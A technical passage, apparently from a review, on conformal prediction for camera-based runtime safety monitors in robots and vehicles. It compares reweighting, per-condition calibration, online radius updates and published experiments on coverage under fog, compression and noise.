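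The researchers estimated the budgets from the test data. For the robot arm, they compared the errors on 800 runs from each side of the shift, using the true margins. That is reasonable for checking a theorem, but a team with 800 labelled foggy runs could calibrate on them directly, without a budget. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the budget is often unknown, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter, as control engineers do with similar quantities. The guarantee then depends on how good the engineer's guess is. This seems acceptable for small differences between a simulator and a laboratory, where an engineer can measure a few cases and leave some room, but there is no obvious basis for guessing how much a particular network's errors will change in fog it has not encountered.

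### Reweighting old runs

Another approach keeps the calibration runs but gives more weight to those that resemble current conditions. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 runs were foggy, and the robot now works in fog half the time. Fog's share has risen from 5 per cent to 50 per cent, so each foggy run gets a weight of 50/5 = 10. Each clear run gets a weight of 50/95, or about 0.53. The developers then find the radius from the weighted list. These weights are likelihood ratios, meaning the probability of an input in current use divided by its probability in calibration. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) showed that correct weights restore the guarantee if the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

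Weighting reduces the effective sample size. The 50 foggy runs now count as much as the other 950 together, so the weighted set is worth only about 190 equally weighted runs. If the calibration set contains no foggy runs, the method cannot work, because reweighting clear runs does not provide evidence about errors in fog.

The relationship between inputs and labels can also change. Compression may remove a pixel from the outline of a distant pedestrian, so that the image matches an uncompressed image of someone farther away. The same pixels then correspond to different distances in calibration and in use, and no weighting based on the pixels alone can correct for that.

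Finally, the ratios have to be estimated. Correia and Louizos tried to learn them with a neural network and found this difficult directly from the images. Using the classifier's output scores worked better, but on the strongest corruptions they tested, the learned weights raised average coverage only from 30 to 48 per cent, against a target of 90 per cent.

### Foggy images without labels

A robot in fog can collect many images but has no labels for them. Correia and Louizos propose a way to use these images. They focus mainly on classification, where a network chooses from a fixed list of labels and conformal prediction returns a set of labels that should include the true one. The score of the true label is unknown, but the network scores every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. Collecting these lowest and highest scores over many unlabelled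 images gives an optimistic and a pessimistic distribution, and the real distribution lies between them.

The method then reweights the labelled calibration data to minimise an upper limit on the coverage error. One version of this limit uses the optimal-transport distance, which is the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into another. For the fog in the worked example, this distance would be exactly 0.50 m. A variant replaces the extremes with labels drawn from the network's own probabilities and labels drawn at random. These usually bracket the truth more closely, but they might not bracket it at all.

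Correia and Louizos tested both variants on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs from the previous section, using 300 labelled clean images and 300 unlabelled corrupted ones. Without correction, coverage averaged 79 per cent at the mildest severity, 59 per cent at the middle one and 30 per cent at the strongest. These are the results for three corruptions at the strongest severity:

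| Method (target 90%) | Fog | JPEG | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.5% | 50.9% | 6.9% |
| Learned likelihood ratios | 57.8% | 66.8% | 22.3% |
| Unlabelled images, lowest and highest scores | 79.1% | 86.1% | 48.7% |
| Unlabelled images, network's and random labels | 81.5% | 88.2% | 66.2% |
| Entropy scaling | 88.2% | 93.2% | 76.1% |
| Calibration on labelled corrupted images | 90.3% | 90.3% | 89.5% |

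Unlabelled images recover most of the coverage lost to fog and JPEG compression, but much less of the coverage lost to noise. Entropy scaling, a method by Kasa and colleagues (2024) that enlarges the prediction sets when the network's probabilities are spread over many labels, appears to work even better. But when Correia and Louizos also changed how often each class appeared, entropy scaling's coverage in fog dropped from 88.2 to 43.2 per cent, hardly better than no correction. The coverage of their own method barely changed. A robot that moves from a quiet campus to a busy street in fog would face both the fog and the change in class frequencies.

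A method can also meet its coverage target and still be of little use. At the strongest severity, calibration on labelled corrupted images reached its target by returning, on average, 339 of the 1,000 possible labels. The equivalent for a predicate monitor would be a radius so large that almost every verdict was "uncertain". A method by Gibbs and colleagues (2023) that adapts the threshold to each image returned 754 labels on average. It took 1.5 seconds per image with 300 calibration images and 30 seconds with 1,000. Both times are far too slow for a robot that processes ten frames a second.

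These results are encouraging for classification, but they do not transfer easily to clearance. ImageNet-C's fog does not depend on distance. Clearance can also take any value in a range, so the lowest and highest possible errors may be very far apart. Correia and Louizos handle numerical outputs by dividing the range into 50 bins, but they tested this only on synthetic data with four input variables, where coverage was slightly too high.

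The method also does not guarantee coverage at the 90 per cent level. It minimises the coverage error averaged over all possible targets, and Correia and Louizos describe their limit for a specific target as "loose and of limited practical utility". The correction can make coverage worse when conditions haven't changed, so they advise checking for a shift first, which requires a working shift detector.

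Collecting the images also takes time. On a dataset of wildlife photographs from different camera sites, 30 unlabelled images were enough to help, as long as there were at least 100 labelled ones. A robot records 30 frames in three seconds, but they all show nearly the same scene. To gather 300 separate ten-second crossings, it would have to cross continuously for 50 minutes, using a radius that might be wrong, and the fog could lift before it finished.

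### One radius per condition

The most direct fix is to calibrate separately for each condition. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, because it divides the data into blocks. In the example, the monitor would use a radius of 0.40 m in clear weather and 0.90 m in fog, and coverage would be 90 per cent in each. The ordinary counting argument applies within each block, without estimating a distance or a weight.

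The developers must instead collect labelled runs in every condition, and the robot must recognise which condition it is in. Five kinds of weather, three light levels and three compression settings make 45 combinations, or 45,000 runs at 1,000 each. Runs in real fog are particularly hard to collect because the team has to wait for fog and then measure true clearances in it. Simulated fog is easier to obtain, but the guarantee then covers only simulated fog, and extending it to real fog requires a new assumption.

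A weather service, a visibility sensor, a person or a shift detector might be used to recognise the condition, but mistakes reduce coverage. For example, a weather station several kilometres away may report clear air while the robot enters a bank of fog by a river. If the robot fails to recognise fog on 20 per cent of its foggy crossings and uses the clear-weather radius for them, its coverage in fog falls from 90 to about 79 per cent.

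A broad category can also hide the same problem as the overall average. Suppose half the runs labelled "fog" are in thin fog, which adds 0.20 m to the estimates, and half are in thick fog, which adds 0.80 m. A single fog radius of about 1.07 m gives 90 per cent coverage overall, but almost 100 per cent in thin fog and 81 per cent in thick fog. Finer categories reduce this difference but need more data. The developers can also use the largest radius whenever they are unsure of the condition, but this produces many more "uncertain" verdicts in good weather.

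Despite these problems, separate calibration looks like the strongest option for conditions that developers can anticipate and reproduce, because its assumptions are concrete enough to test. It does not help with conditions they did not anticipate.

### Learning from failures on the road

All the methods so far fix the radius from data collected beforehand or in a batch. Online conformal prediction adjusts it after every outcome. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, give the standard rule:

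new radius = old radius + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.05 m, each failure raises the radius by 4.5 cm and each success lowers it by 0.5 cm. The increases and decreases cancel out when one bound in ten fails.

This rule does not require exchangeable data. The long-run failure rate approaches 10 per cent even if the weather changes constantly or an adversary chooses the data. For errors between 0 and B, the observed failure rate after T outcomes is within (B + η)/(ηT) of the target. With B = 2 m and underestimates counted as zero, it takes 4,100 outcomes to guarantee a failure rate within one percentage point of the target.

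But a long-run average allows many failures at the start of a foggy period. In the worked example, the radius would take roughly 40 crossings to grow from 0.40 to 0.80 m, and about 12 bounds would fail during those crossings. At 0.80 m, coverage in fog would be about 83 per cent. A larger η speeds up the adjustment but makes the radius fluctuate more in steady weather.

A more serious objection is that the rule depends on whether each bound held, which can't be checked without the true clearance, and the robot lacks that in use. An operator might instead count every crossing without a collision as a success. The radius would then shrink by 0.5 cm each time and fall from 0.40 m to zero in 80 crossings, even if the robot had repeatedly passed people at 90 cm.

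Wang and colleagues tested the effect of incorrect feedback by randomly flipping outcomes in an image-classification test with 100 classes. The prediction sets became too large. Most bounds hold, so random flips turn more successes into reported failures than failures into reported successes. If 5 per cent of reports are flipped, the update rule settles at about 94 per cent coverage instead of 90. If 10 per cent are flipped, false reports alone reach the permitted failure rate, and the radius grows until it covers everything.

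Errors on a robot are unlikely to be so evenly distributed. Someone who reviews foggy footage, or a second camera network that makes the same mistakes as the first, will probably miss real failures more often than report false ones. If half of all failures go unreported, coverage settles at 80 per cent. If nine in ten go unreported, the bound can fail every time while the logged failure rate stays at the intended 10 per cent. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the damage depends on the imbalance between false reports of failure and false reports of success, plus a term for the drift that wrong updates cause.

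They propose two remedies. The simpler one ignores the feedback whenever the radius is outside the range of possible errors, because the true outcome is then certain. The other also tests the feedback channel by occasionally setting the radius to one of its extremes. The bound must hold at the largest value, so any reported failure there is false. It should fail at the smallest, so any reported success there is false. The method uses these tests to estimate how often the feedback is wrong and corrects for it. In the classification test, both remedies achieved the 90 per cent target with smaller sets than the standard rule.

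On a crossing robot, the probe with the smallest radius would in effect switch off the safety allowance with people nearby. The developers could avoid this by probing a copy of the monitor whose verdicts the robot ignores. The correction also assumes that feedback errors follow a stable pattern, such as a constant error rate or a limited number of changes within each period. Fog can break this assumption too, because the reviewer or second sensor may start making more mistakes at the same time as the monitor.

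Hoxha and colleagues leave adaptive methods for their image-based monitor to future work. The most realistic feedback would probably come after each working shift, when people or better instruments could establish the true clearances from recordings and the developers could update the radius before the next shift. That could work for gradual changes such as an ageing camera or a new season, but the update would come too late for fog that arrives at eight in the morning and lifts by ten.

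## Experiments on learned predicate monitors

Few experiments have compared a camera-based predicate monitor's verdicts with the truth. The most thorough is the study by Hoxha and colleagues that introduced the crossroad monitor. It includes images with fog, compression and noise, but reports only combined results for them.

### Earlier monitors

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checked the output of an object detector in a driving simulator against temporal rules. One rule required that any object detected with more than 80 per cent confidence away from the edges of the image had also been detected in the previous frame with more than 70 per cent confidence. Another required an object's outlines in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30 per cent. The test scenes included a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset.

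The monitor took only about 0.6 milliseconds per frame with ten objects in view, but the experiments did not measure how often its verdicts were right. Consistency rules like these can catch a detector that loses a pedestrian for one frame, but not one that never finds the pedestrian, because an object missing from every frame doesn't violate them.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, trained networks to predict from noisy measurements whether a system would soon reach an unsafe state. One version predicted this directly from the measurements, while another estimated the system's state first. Accuracy exceeded 99 per cent on most of the six simulated systems and tended to be higher for the version that estimated the state. The noise was drawn afresh at each step, from the same distribution in training and in use. The experiments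 therefore provide little evidence of how the networks would perform in fog, which persists from one step to the next, or under disturbances absent from the training data.

### Rolling and direct estimates

The crossroad monitor evaluates rules about seven predicates over the present moment and up to 16 moments immediately before it. Hoxha and colleagues built it in two ways.

The rolling monitor estimates and stores the seven current margins. When an operator asks about a rule, it combines the stored margins by taking minimums and maximums. The direct monitor, which the paper calls the semantic-basis monitor, estimates the combined values themselves. For each predicate, it outputs the lowest and highest margin over the last 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17 moments. This makes 70 numbers, compared with 119 for a complete 17-moment history of the seven margins.

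The rolling monitor has less to learn because it only has to describe the present. The direct monitor must also learn how the recent past affects each result, even though both networks receive only the four latest images. The rolling monitor keeps the estimates it made from earlier frames, but the direct monitor has no such record. If a pedestrian came too close ten frames ago, the direct monitor can only estimate this from where people are now and how they are moving.

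### Calibration before or after combining

The two designs also calculate the conformal radius at different stages. The rolling monitor calibrates on the errors in individual frames before combining them, while the direct monitor calibrates on the error in the minimum after combining them. Suppose a pedestrian's true clearance was 8 m in one frame and 1.2 m in the next, and the network estimated 10 m and 1.2 m. The lowest clearance is correct, so the error in the first frame doesn't affect an "always" rule. The rolling monitor's score for this run is still 2 m, whereas a direct monitor that estimated the minimum as 1.2 m would have a score of zero.

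A longer window gives the rolling monitor more chances to include a large but harmless error, so its radius grows. The direct monitor's radius grows much less. These are the crossroad results for rules that require the front margin to stay at or above zero, with a 90 per cent coverage target and 500 test episodes:

| Length of "always" rule | Monitor | Radius, random moment | Moments certified safe | Radius, whole episode | Moments certified safe |
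|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moments | Rolling | 0.21 | 98.6% | 6.67 | 53.0% |
| 2 moments | Direct | 0.33 | 98.9% | 5.78 | 54.2% |
| 5 moments | Rolling | 0.38 | 95.8% | 6.67 | 49.1% |
| 5 moments | Direct | 0.39 | 96.7% | 5.82 | 49.8% |
| 17 moments | Rolling | 2.25 | 60.0% | 6.67 | 36.2% |
| 17 moments | Direct | 0.56 | 87.4% | 5.61 | 36.5% |

The rolling monitor has the smaller radius for the shortest rule, but even there it certifies slightly fewer moments. This is probably because the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, which makes the monitor more cautious than its radius alone would.

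Its radius grows almost elevenfold between the shortest and longest rules. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, it would grow by only about half. The network must therefore make occasional very large errors, which a longer window is more likely to contain. One possible cause is that the directional predicates count only people within 45 degrees of a given direction. If the network places someone just outside this cone when they are just inside it, the estimated clearance could jump by several metres.

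The whole-episode guarantee is conservative for the same reason. It covers the worst error at any time in the episode, so the rolling monitor's radius is 6.67 for every length of rule. The network therefore overestimated the front margin by at least 6.67 at some moment in about a tenth of the 1,000 calibration episodes. If the unit is metres, as the scenario's 1.0 m safe distance suggests, a robot with this guarantee must treat a pedestrian 7 m ahead as possibly too close. Under the shortest rule, the monitor certifies only about half the moments, although nearly all are safe.

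Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor regains the advantage on both of their benchmarks under this guarantee. In their table, its radii are smaller than the direct monitor's on the Waymo benchmark, but the direct monitor's radius is still smaller on the crossroad benchmark.

### One calibration for many rules

An operator may want to change the safety rule after the monitor is in service, for example by lengthening the window from five frames to nine. Both designs allow this without retraining because minimum and maximum are monotone, meaning that lowering an input can never raise the result.

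Suppose the true margins in two frames are 0.5 and 0.2 m, and the monitor's lower bounds are 0.3 and 0.1 m. The minimum of the bounds, 0.1 m, is below the true minimum of 0.2 m, and their maximum, 0.3 m, is below the true maximum of 0.5 m. The operators "and", "or", "always" and "at some time" combine margins by taking minimums and maximums. If all the basic bounds hold simultaneously, the bound computed for every rule in the family therefore holds too, however the operators are nested.

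"Not" is excluded because it reverses the order. A lower bound on clearance does not limit how far away a person might be, so it cannot establish that the person is *not* at least 1 m away. An engineer who needs such a rule has to define the opposite condition as a separate predicate.

Without the shared calibration, the usual method is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure rate among the separate bounds. With 17 frames and a total of 10 per cent, each bound may fail in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Hoxha and colleagues tested a baseline of this kind. Its radius for the 17-moment rule was 6.68, compared with 2.25 for the rolling monitor and 0.56 for the direct one. The correction makes the bounds wider than necessary here because errors in neighbouring frames often occur together.

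Hoxha and colleagues recalculated the radii in the table separately for each rule, so these differ from the radii that cover the whole family. The recalculation uses stored calibration errors and needs no new images, but it gives each rule its own 10 per cent failure allowance. If a robot checked five rules at once with these radii, the chance that at least one bound failed could be as high as 50 per cent. A single radius for all the rules would avoid this, but it would be at least as large as the largest of the separate radii.

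### Precise verdicts and missed dangers

The second benchmark uses recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each scenario lasts 8.8 seconds and contains 88 moments. Hoxha and colleagues trained on 50,000 scenarios, calibrated on 1,066 and tested on 567. The road users' movements are real, but the researchers rendered the scenes as bird's-eye images of 64 by 64 pixels. The monitor never received a camera frame, so the experiment does not show how it would perform on camera images in any weather.

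Coverage stayed above 90 per cent for every rule, as intended. One rule required a safety-critical predicate, p_s, to hold for the last five moments. The direct monitor was right 98.5 per cent of the times it reported "safe", but worryingly, it also reported "safe" for 31.9 per cent of the unsafe moments.

Both figures are correct, as a calculation with 10,000 moments shows. The rule held in 96 per cent of them, leaving 400 unsafe moments. The monitor certified 85.0 per cent, or 8,500, as safe, and 1.5 per cent of those certificates were wrong. It therefore certified about 128 of the 400 unsafe moments as safe, or 31.9 per cent. A program that always reported "safe" would have been right 96 per cent of the time, so the monitor's 98.5 per cent is an improvement of only 2.5 percentage points.

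| Monitor for p_s | Guarantee | Radius | All moments certified safe | Unsafe moments certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Random moment | 2.11 | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| Rolling | Random moment | 2.25 | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Bonferroni baseline | Random moment | 7.74 | 30.5% | 1.9% |
| Direct | Whole episode | 6.02 | 52.0% | 0% |
| Rolling | Whole episode | 5.29 | 46.1% | 0% |

The direct and rolling monitors have almost the same radius, yet the direct one passes three times as many unsafe moments. This may be partly because one of the five moments in the rule is older than the oldest image in its memory. The whole-episode guarantee removed the false safe verdicts in this test, but it also removed more than a third of the direct monitor's certificates. For a robot among pedestrians, that loss may be acceptable, provided that stopping or slowing down is safe.

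Other predicates gave less alarming results. For one that held in only 62 per cent of moments, the direct monitor classified 7.4 per cent of the unsafe moments as safe, and 91.4 per cent of its safe verdicts were correct. The monitor with the lower precision therefore missed a smaller share of unsafe moments. Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe moments are, so a developer who compared monitors by precision alone could choose the worse one.

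The crossroad results have a similar problem. For the rule that the front and left margins both hold for five moments, the reported rate of unsafe moments certified safe is 0.1 per cent. But 98 per cent of moments were safe, and the direct monitor certified 76.1 per cent of all moments with 99.8 per cent precision, which implies that it certified about 8 per cent of the unsafe moments. The reported 0.1 per cent may instead be a share of all moments.

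For the 17-moment rule, Hoxha and colleagues report that 100 per cent of moments were safe and give no false safe rate. But 0.3 per cent of the direct monitor's certificates were wrong, so some moments must have been unsafe. If the 100 per cent was rounded, at most 0.5 per cent of moments were unsafe, and the monitor certified more than 40 per cent of those as safe. Unsafe moments were rare, and the exact rate is uncertain. Still, the direct monitor's fourfold advantage in radius looks less attractive if it misses such a large share of violations.

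### Nuisances inside and outside the calibration set

If the calibration episodes match the fog the robot meets in use, the overall guarantee can hold, but it does not apply to foggy episodes on their own. In the worst case, if a tenth of the episodes were foggy, the bound could fail in all of them and hold in the rest.

Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, describe the same problem for vehicles that may turn left, turn right or go straight. Accurate predictions for common manoeuvres can compensate for poor predictions for a rare one. They therefore calibrate each manoeuvre separately.

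A monitor's guarantee does not cover nuisances missing from its calibration data, including a familiar nuisance at a new strength. For example, a monitor calibrated in fog with 300 m visibility has no guarantee at 50 m.

Hoxha and colleagues show crossroad images under fog, compression and noise, but they do not report coverage, radius or false safe verdicts separately for each. They also do not test a nuisance that was absent from calibration. Their results are good evidence that the method works when the test episodes resemble the calibration episodes, but they do not show whether it works in unfamiliar fog.

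The researchers could answer this without new theory by training and calibrating the monitor on clear, compressed and noisy episodes and testing it on foggy ones. They could then repeat the experiment, leaving out the compressed episodes and then the noisy ones instead. The simulator already supplies the true clearances.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj show how much such a breakdown can reveal, though their monitor does not estimate predicates. It compares a driving model's written explanation for a clean image with its explanation for a degraded copy. If the explanation changes, the monitor raises an alarm that the planned path has changed too.

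| Degradation | Correct alarms | Miss rate | Alarm rate when the path was acceptable | Implied share of cases with a changed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 81.9% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 18% |
| Heavy fog | 84.1% | 40.0% | 10.2% | 47% |
| Weakest noise | 81.8% | 21.3% | 4.1% | 19% |
| Strongest noise | 84.9% | 36.7% | 27.1% | 71% |

The last column follows from the other three. In heavy fog the monitor misses far more of the changed paths than in light fog and raises more false alarms, yet the proportion of alarms that are correct rises slightly because changed paths are more common. This monitor could not run on a robot in fog because it needs a clear image of the same scene.

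Another option is to adapt the network to new images. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict from recent camera images whether a car will stay on its track. When their system detects a distribution shift, it adjusts the part of the network that judges safety. Because it has no labels for the new images, it makes this adjustment by pushing the network toward more decisive answers. They report that this kept accuracy high under shift on two simulated tasks and on small physical racing cars.

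If fog makes every pedestrian look farther away, the method could make the network more confident in the same wrong answer, because nothing in the unlabelled images would reveal the error. Changing the network also changes its errors, so a conformal radius calculated for the old network would need to be rechecked.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to be more cautious where it has little data. It uses a learned model of how a system moves between states, with a range for each probability instead of a single value. The ranges stay wide for rarely visited states, and the monitor assumes the worst value within them. In simulated tests with aircraft and robots, the monitor almost always estimated the risk at or above its ideal value, while an ordinary model underestimated it in nearly half the cases on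 one benchmark.

This property is appealing in rare weather, since a conformal radius doesn't grow merely because a situation is rare. But the model has to include the situation. On a board-game benchmark where the researchers withheld some variables, the cautious monitor also underestimated the risk at times. The main tests used at most a few thousand states and no images, so applying the method to a foggy street would go far beyond them.

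### How errors pass through a rule

Persistent errors make false safe verdicts far more likely under an "always" rule, as in the earlier example of a pedestrian 0.9 m away. The table extends that example to other cases, again with a 1 m limit, an error standard deviation of 0.1 m and no safety allowance. The true clearance is the same in all five frames.

| Rule over five frames | True clearance | Possible mistake | Independent errors | Same error in every frame |
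|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at least 1 m | 0.9 m | False safe verdict | 0.01% | 16% |
| Always at least 1 m | 1.1 m | False alarm | 58% | 16% |
| At least 1 m at some time | 0.9 m | False safe verdict | 58% | 16% |
| At least 1 m at some time | 1.1 m | False alarm | 0.01% | 16% |

Under the "at some time" rule, persistent errors are less dangerous than independent ones, because independent errors give the monitor five chances to report a clearance that never existed.

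Fog can be worse than either column shows, because it may bias the estimates in one direction. If it adds 0.2 m to every estimate and the independent errors stay the same size, the "always" rule passes a pedestrian at 0.9 m in 42 per cent of cases, losing most of the protection that independent errors gave it. The "at some time" rule passes the same pedestrian in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, which makes it almost useless.

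The rolling monitor can also prolong a brief error. If a burst of noise makes one margin far too low, that estimate stays in the buffer and can cause a false alarm at every step until it leaves the window, which takes 17 steps for the longest rule. The direct monitor drops the bad frame after four steps. It might also learn to average out noise that differs between its four images, though not a bias they share.

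The same problem arises when a monitor combines different conditions instead of different frames. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimated the probability that each condition behind a safety proof still held, then multiplied these estimates (*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*). In a simulation of a car that had to climb a hill, the combined estimate differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.24 and 0.29 for the two separate monitors.

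Ruchkin and colleagues warn that treating the conditions as independent may not be cautious if their failures share a cause, such as fog that disables two cameras meant to back each other up.

### Reference images as predicates

Embedding Temporal Logic, the method of Kapoor and colleagues, compares the embeddings (the encoder's outputs) of the current image and a reference image, such as one of an empty gripper. The margin is a threshold minus the distance between the two embeddings.

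In an example from the paper, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances in four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The predicate holds in the first three frames and fails in the fourth, where the gripper has grasped an object, so an "always" rule over the four frames fails.

Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold either by balancing missed events against false detections on labelled calibration data or by using conformal prediction. The conformal method looks at the frames in each calibration run where the predicate truly holds and finds the one whose embedding is farthest from the reference. It then chooses a threshold large enough to include that frame in most runs. With a 90 per cent target, the monitor should miss no frame where the predicate holds in at least nine out of ten runs.

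This guarantee limits only missed detections, so its value for safety depends on the predicate. A generous threshold helps with "the robot is near the obstacle", because a missed detection is the dangerous error there. With "the path is clear", it accepts more scenes as clear and could produce more false safe verdicts. An engineer would have to phrase each predicate to describe the danger.

The first test used 100 runs of a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that moves forward at constant speed and can only steer. For the predicate "has reached the goal", the conformal threshold reduced the miss rate from 17 to 7 per cent, but the share of detections that were correct also fell, from 87 to 79 per cent. The conformal threshold made almost no difference to detecting when the car entered a zone it should avoid. The miss rate rose from 6 to 8 per cent, and about three in ten detections were false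 with either threshold.

On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method averaged an F1 score of 0.817 with its balanced threshold, compared with 0.790 for the better of two competing methods. F1 combines missed and false detections into one number, and a perfect score is 1. With the conformal threshold, which is the method's safety-oriented setting, the average was 0.789, so the method no longer had an advantage.

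The last tests used DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. On five multi-phase tasks, the method scored 0.813 on average, compared with 0.390 for a small vision-language model that answered questions about the images. The method identified the correct order of the phases in four of the five tasks.

A separate DROID test of grasping and releasing objects was less successful. Only 16 per cent of the monitor's "released" labels were correct, because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. The monitor got the order of grasp and release right in all 15 test episodes, but the published figures imply that it labelled nearly every frame "released". A monitor that does this would almost always pass the ordering test, because it would report a release after any grasp.

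None of these experiments added fog, compression or noise, so their effect on the thresholds can only be inferred. In the gripper example, the third frame is only 0.006 inside the threshold. If haze moved its embedding 0.01 farther from the reference, the predicate would be false for that frame even though the gripper was still empty. For a predicate that describes danger, such as "near the obstacle", the same shift would cause a false safe verdict.

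Fog could also move embeddings closer together. When haze hides a distant pedestrian's outline, the image looks more like one of an empty path, and its embedding might then fall within the threshold for "the path is clear". The encoder would determine which of these effects dominates, and an encoder that had learned to ignore weather might show neither.

Researchers could test this by adding fog to the existing images, without relabeling them, and measuring how far the embeddings move. They could also include foggy runs in the calibration set, which would probably raise the conformal threshold and recover some missed detections. But if the encoder made two scenes indistinguishable, any threshold that included one would also include the other.

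## Experiments on confidence and coverage with artificially degraded images

Hoxha and colleagues did not report their monitor's performance under each nuisance separately, but many researchers have done so for ordinary image models. They calibrate a network on clean photographs, then test it on degraded ones. Most of these networks name the object in a picture or draw a box around it, and none checks a safety rule over time, so the results do not give a predicate monitor's error rate. But a monitor contains the same kind of network, and its developers set its safety allowance in much the same way, so it can fail in the same ways.

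### Accuracy, confidence and thresholds

Suppose a detector scores each part of an image from 0 to 1 and reports a pedestrian wherever the score is at least 0.5. In clear weather, pedestrians score about 0.8 and empty pavement about 0.1.

In dense fog, pedestrians and pavement might both score 0.1. The network can no longer distinguish them, so no threshold would help. In thinner fog, pedestrians might score 0.4 and pavement 0.05. The scores still separate the two perfectly, but the network misses every pedestrian because their scores fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would detect every pedestrian without mistaking pavement for one.

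A network is overconfident when its scores are higher than its success rate, for example when only 60 of 100 reports with a score of 0.9 are correct. Recalibration, which converts raw scores into realistic probabilities, could lower those scores to 0.6, but the same 40 reports would still be wrong.

Lost accuracy, overconfidence and a displaced threshold can each reduce coverage, so an engineer can't tell from coverage alone which one to fix. *CRS-Bench* (2026) measured two of these effects separately on medical images. Across 43 test cases, the drop in the networks' ability to separate classes correlated only moderately with the drop in their calibration (r = 0.63). In six further tests, recalibration cut the calibration error by 54 to 77 per cent but barely changed the networks' ability to separate classes.

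### Confidence as fog thickens

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added increasingly thick fog to photographs and tested five small vision-language models (VLMs), networks that answer questions about images. Each model had to identify an object marked with a red box, choosing from four answers, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 300 photographs:

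| Visibility | Correct answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 99% | 95% |
| 62.5 m | 98% | 95% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 93% |
| 7.8 m | 36% | 89% |
| 1.95 m | 22% | 90% |

The model's stated confidence also averaged 90 per cent for a plain grey image. Telling it to give a low number if the image was unclear slightly raised its stated confidence in the thickest fog, to 96 per cent. Confidence calculated from the models' internal probabilities was no better. At 1.95 m it averaged between 68 and 84 per cent in four of the five models. The fifth model's confidence fell with its accuracy but was too low throughout.

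Internal confidence was still useful in lighter fog. At 62.5 m, a randomly chosen right answer from Qwen3-VL-2B had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 98 per cent of the time. This fell to 89 per cent at 15.6 m and 53 per cent at 1.95 m, little better than chance. Recalibration might therefore make the confidence scores usable at 15.6 m but not at 1.95 m. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) makes the same point about temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration that divides a network's raw scores by a constant. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme but adds no information about which answers are right.

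The results for yes-or-no questions are more worrying for predicates. Fauzan and Surya also asked whether the marked object belonged to a named category. In the thickest fog, three of the models answered "No" at least 99 per cent of the time when the correct answer was "Yes", with an average internal confidence between 92 and 100 per cent. In fog, a predicate network with the same bias would give false safe verdicts if asked "Is there a person in the path?" and false alarms if asked "Is the path clear?" Developers could test for this bias by giving the network blank images and checking which answer it defaults to.

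Letting a model decline to answer helped in some cases. At 7.8 m, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85 per cent of the identification questions, but only 53 per cent when the option was worded "I don't know". The four more confident models hardly ever declined the yes-or-no questions, even with the better wording. An option to decline may therefore work for one question but not for another about the same image.

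The distances in the photographs are approximate because another network estimated them. Fauzan and Surya define visibility as the distance at which 2 per cent of contrast remains. The usual threshold is 5 per cent, which would make their 15.6 m about 12 m. Few robots will meet fog that thick, but the marked objects were large and mostly close. A small, distant pedestrian would disappear in much thinner fog.

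### Coverage from severity 1 to 5

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested conformal prediction on three vision-language classifiers, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. These match an image to the most suitable of 1,000 text labels. Sharma and Dutta calibrated them on clean photographs for 90 per cent coverage, then tested them on images from ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise, JPEG compression or motion blur. They did not include fog. Coverage averaged over the three corruptions was:

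| Model | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| SigLIP | 88.5% | 70.0% |

Gaussian noise was the most damaging, reducing SigLIP's coverage to 53 per cent at severity 5, while JPEG compression had a milder effect.

These figures are for a scoring rule called adaptive prediction sets (APS). It starts with the most probable label and keeps adding labels as long as their combined probability stays within a calibrated limit. A simpler rule, LAC, includes every label whose own probability reaches a calibrated minimum.

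Suppose the APS limit is 0.95 and the LAC minimum is 0.10. For a clean photograph, the network gives "person" a probability of 0.70 and "bicycle" 0.15, and both rules include these two labels. Noise then spreads the probability over so many labels that none has more than 0.08, and "person" has 0.05. LAC returns no labels because none reaches its minimum. APS adds dozens of labels before it reaches its limit, and "person" is probably one of them.

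Under strong corruption, LAC coverage in Sharma and Dutta's experiment fell to between 15 and 32 per cent. Part of the drop occurs because the threshold no longer suits the corrupted images, so the true label can be the most probable one and still fall below the minimum. APS avoids that failure, but it still misses the true label when the network puts nearly all the probability on wrong ones. Its coverage also depends on very large sets, which averaged 146 to 271 labels under the strongest Gaussian noise, compared with 5 to 12 on clean photographs.

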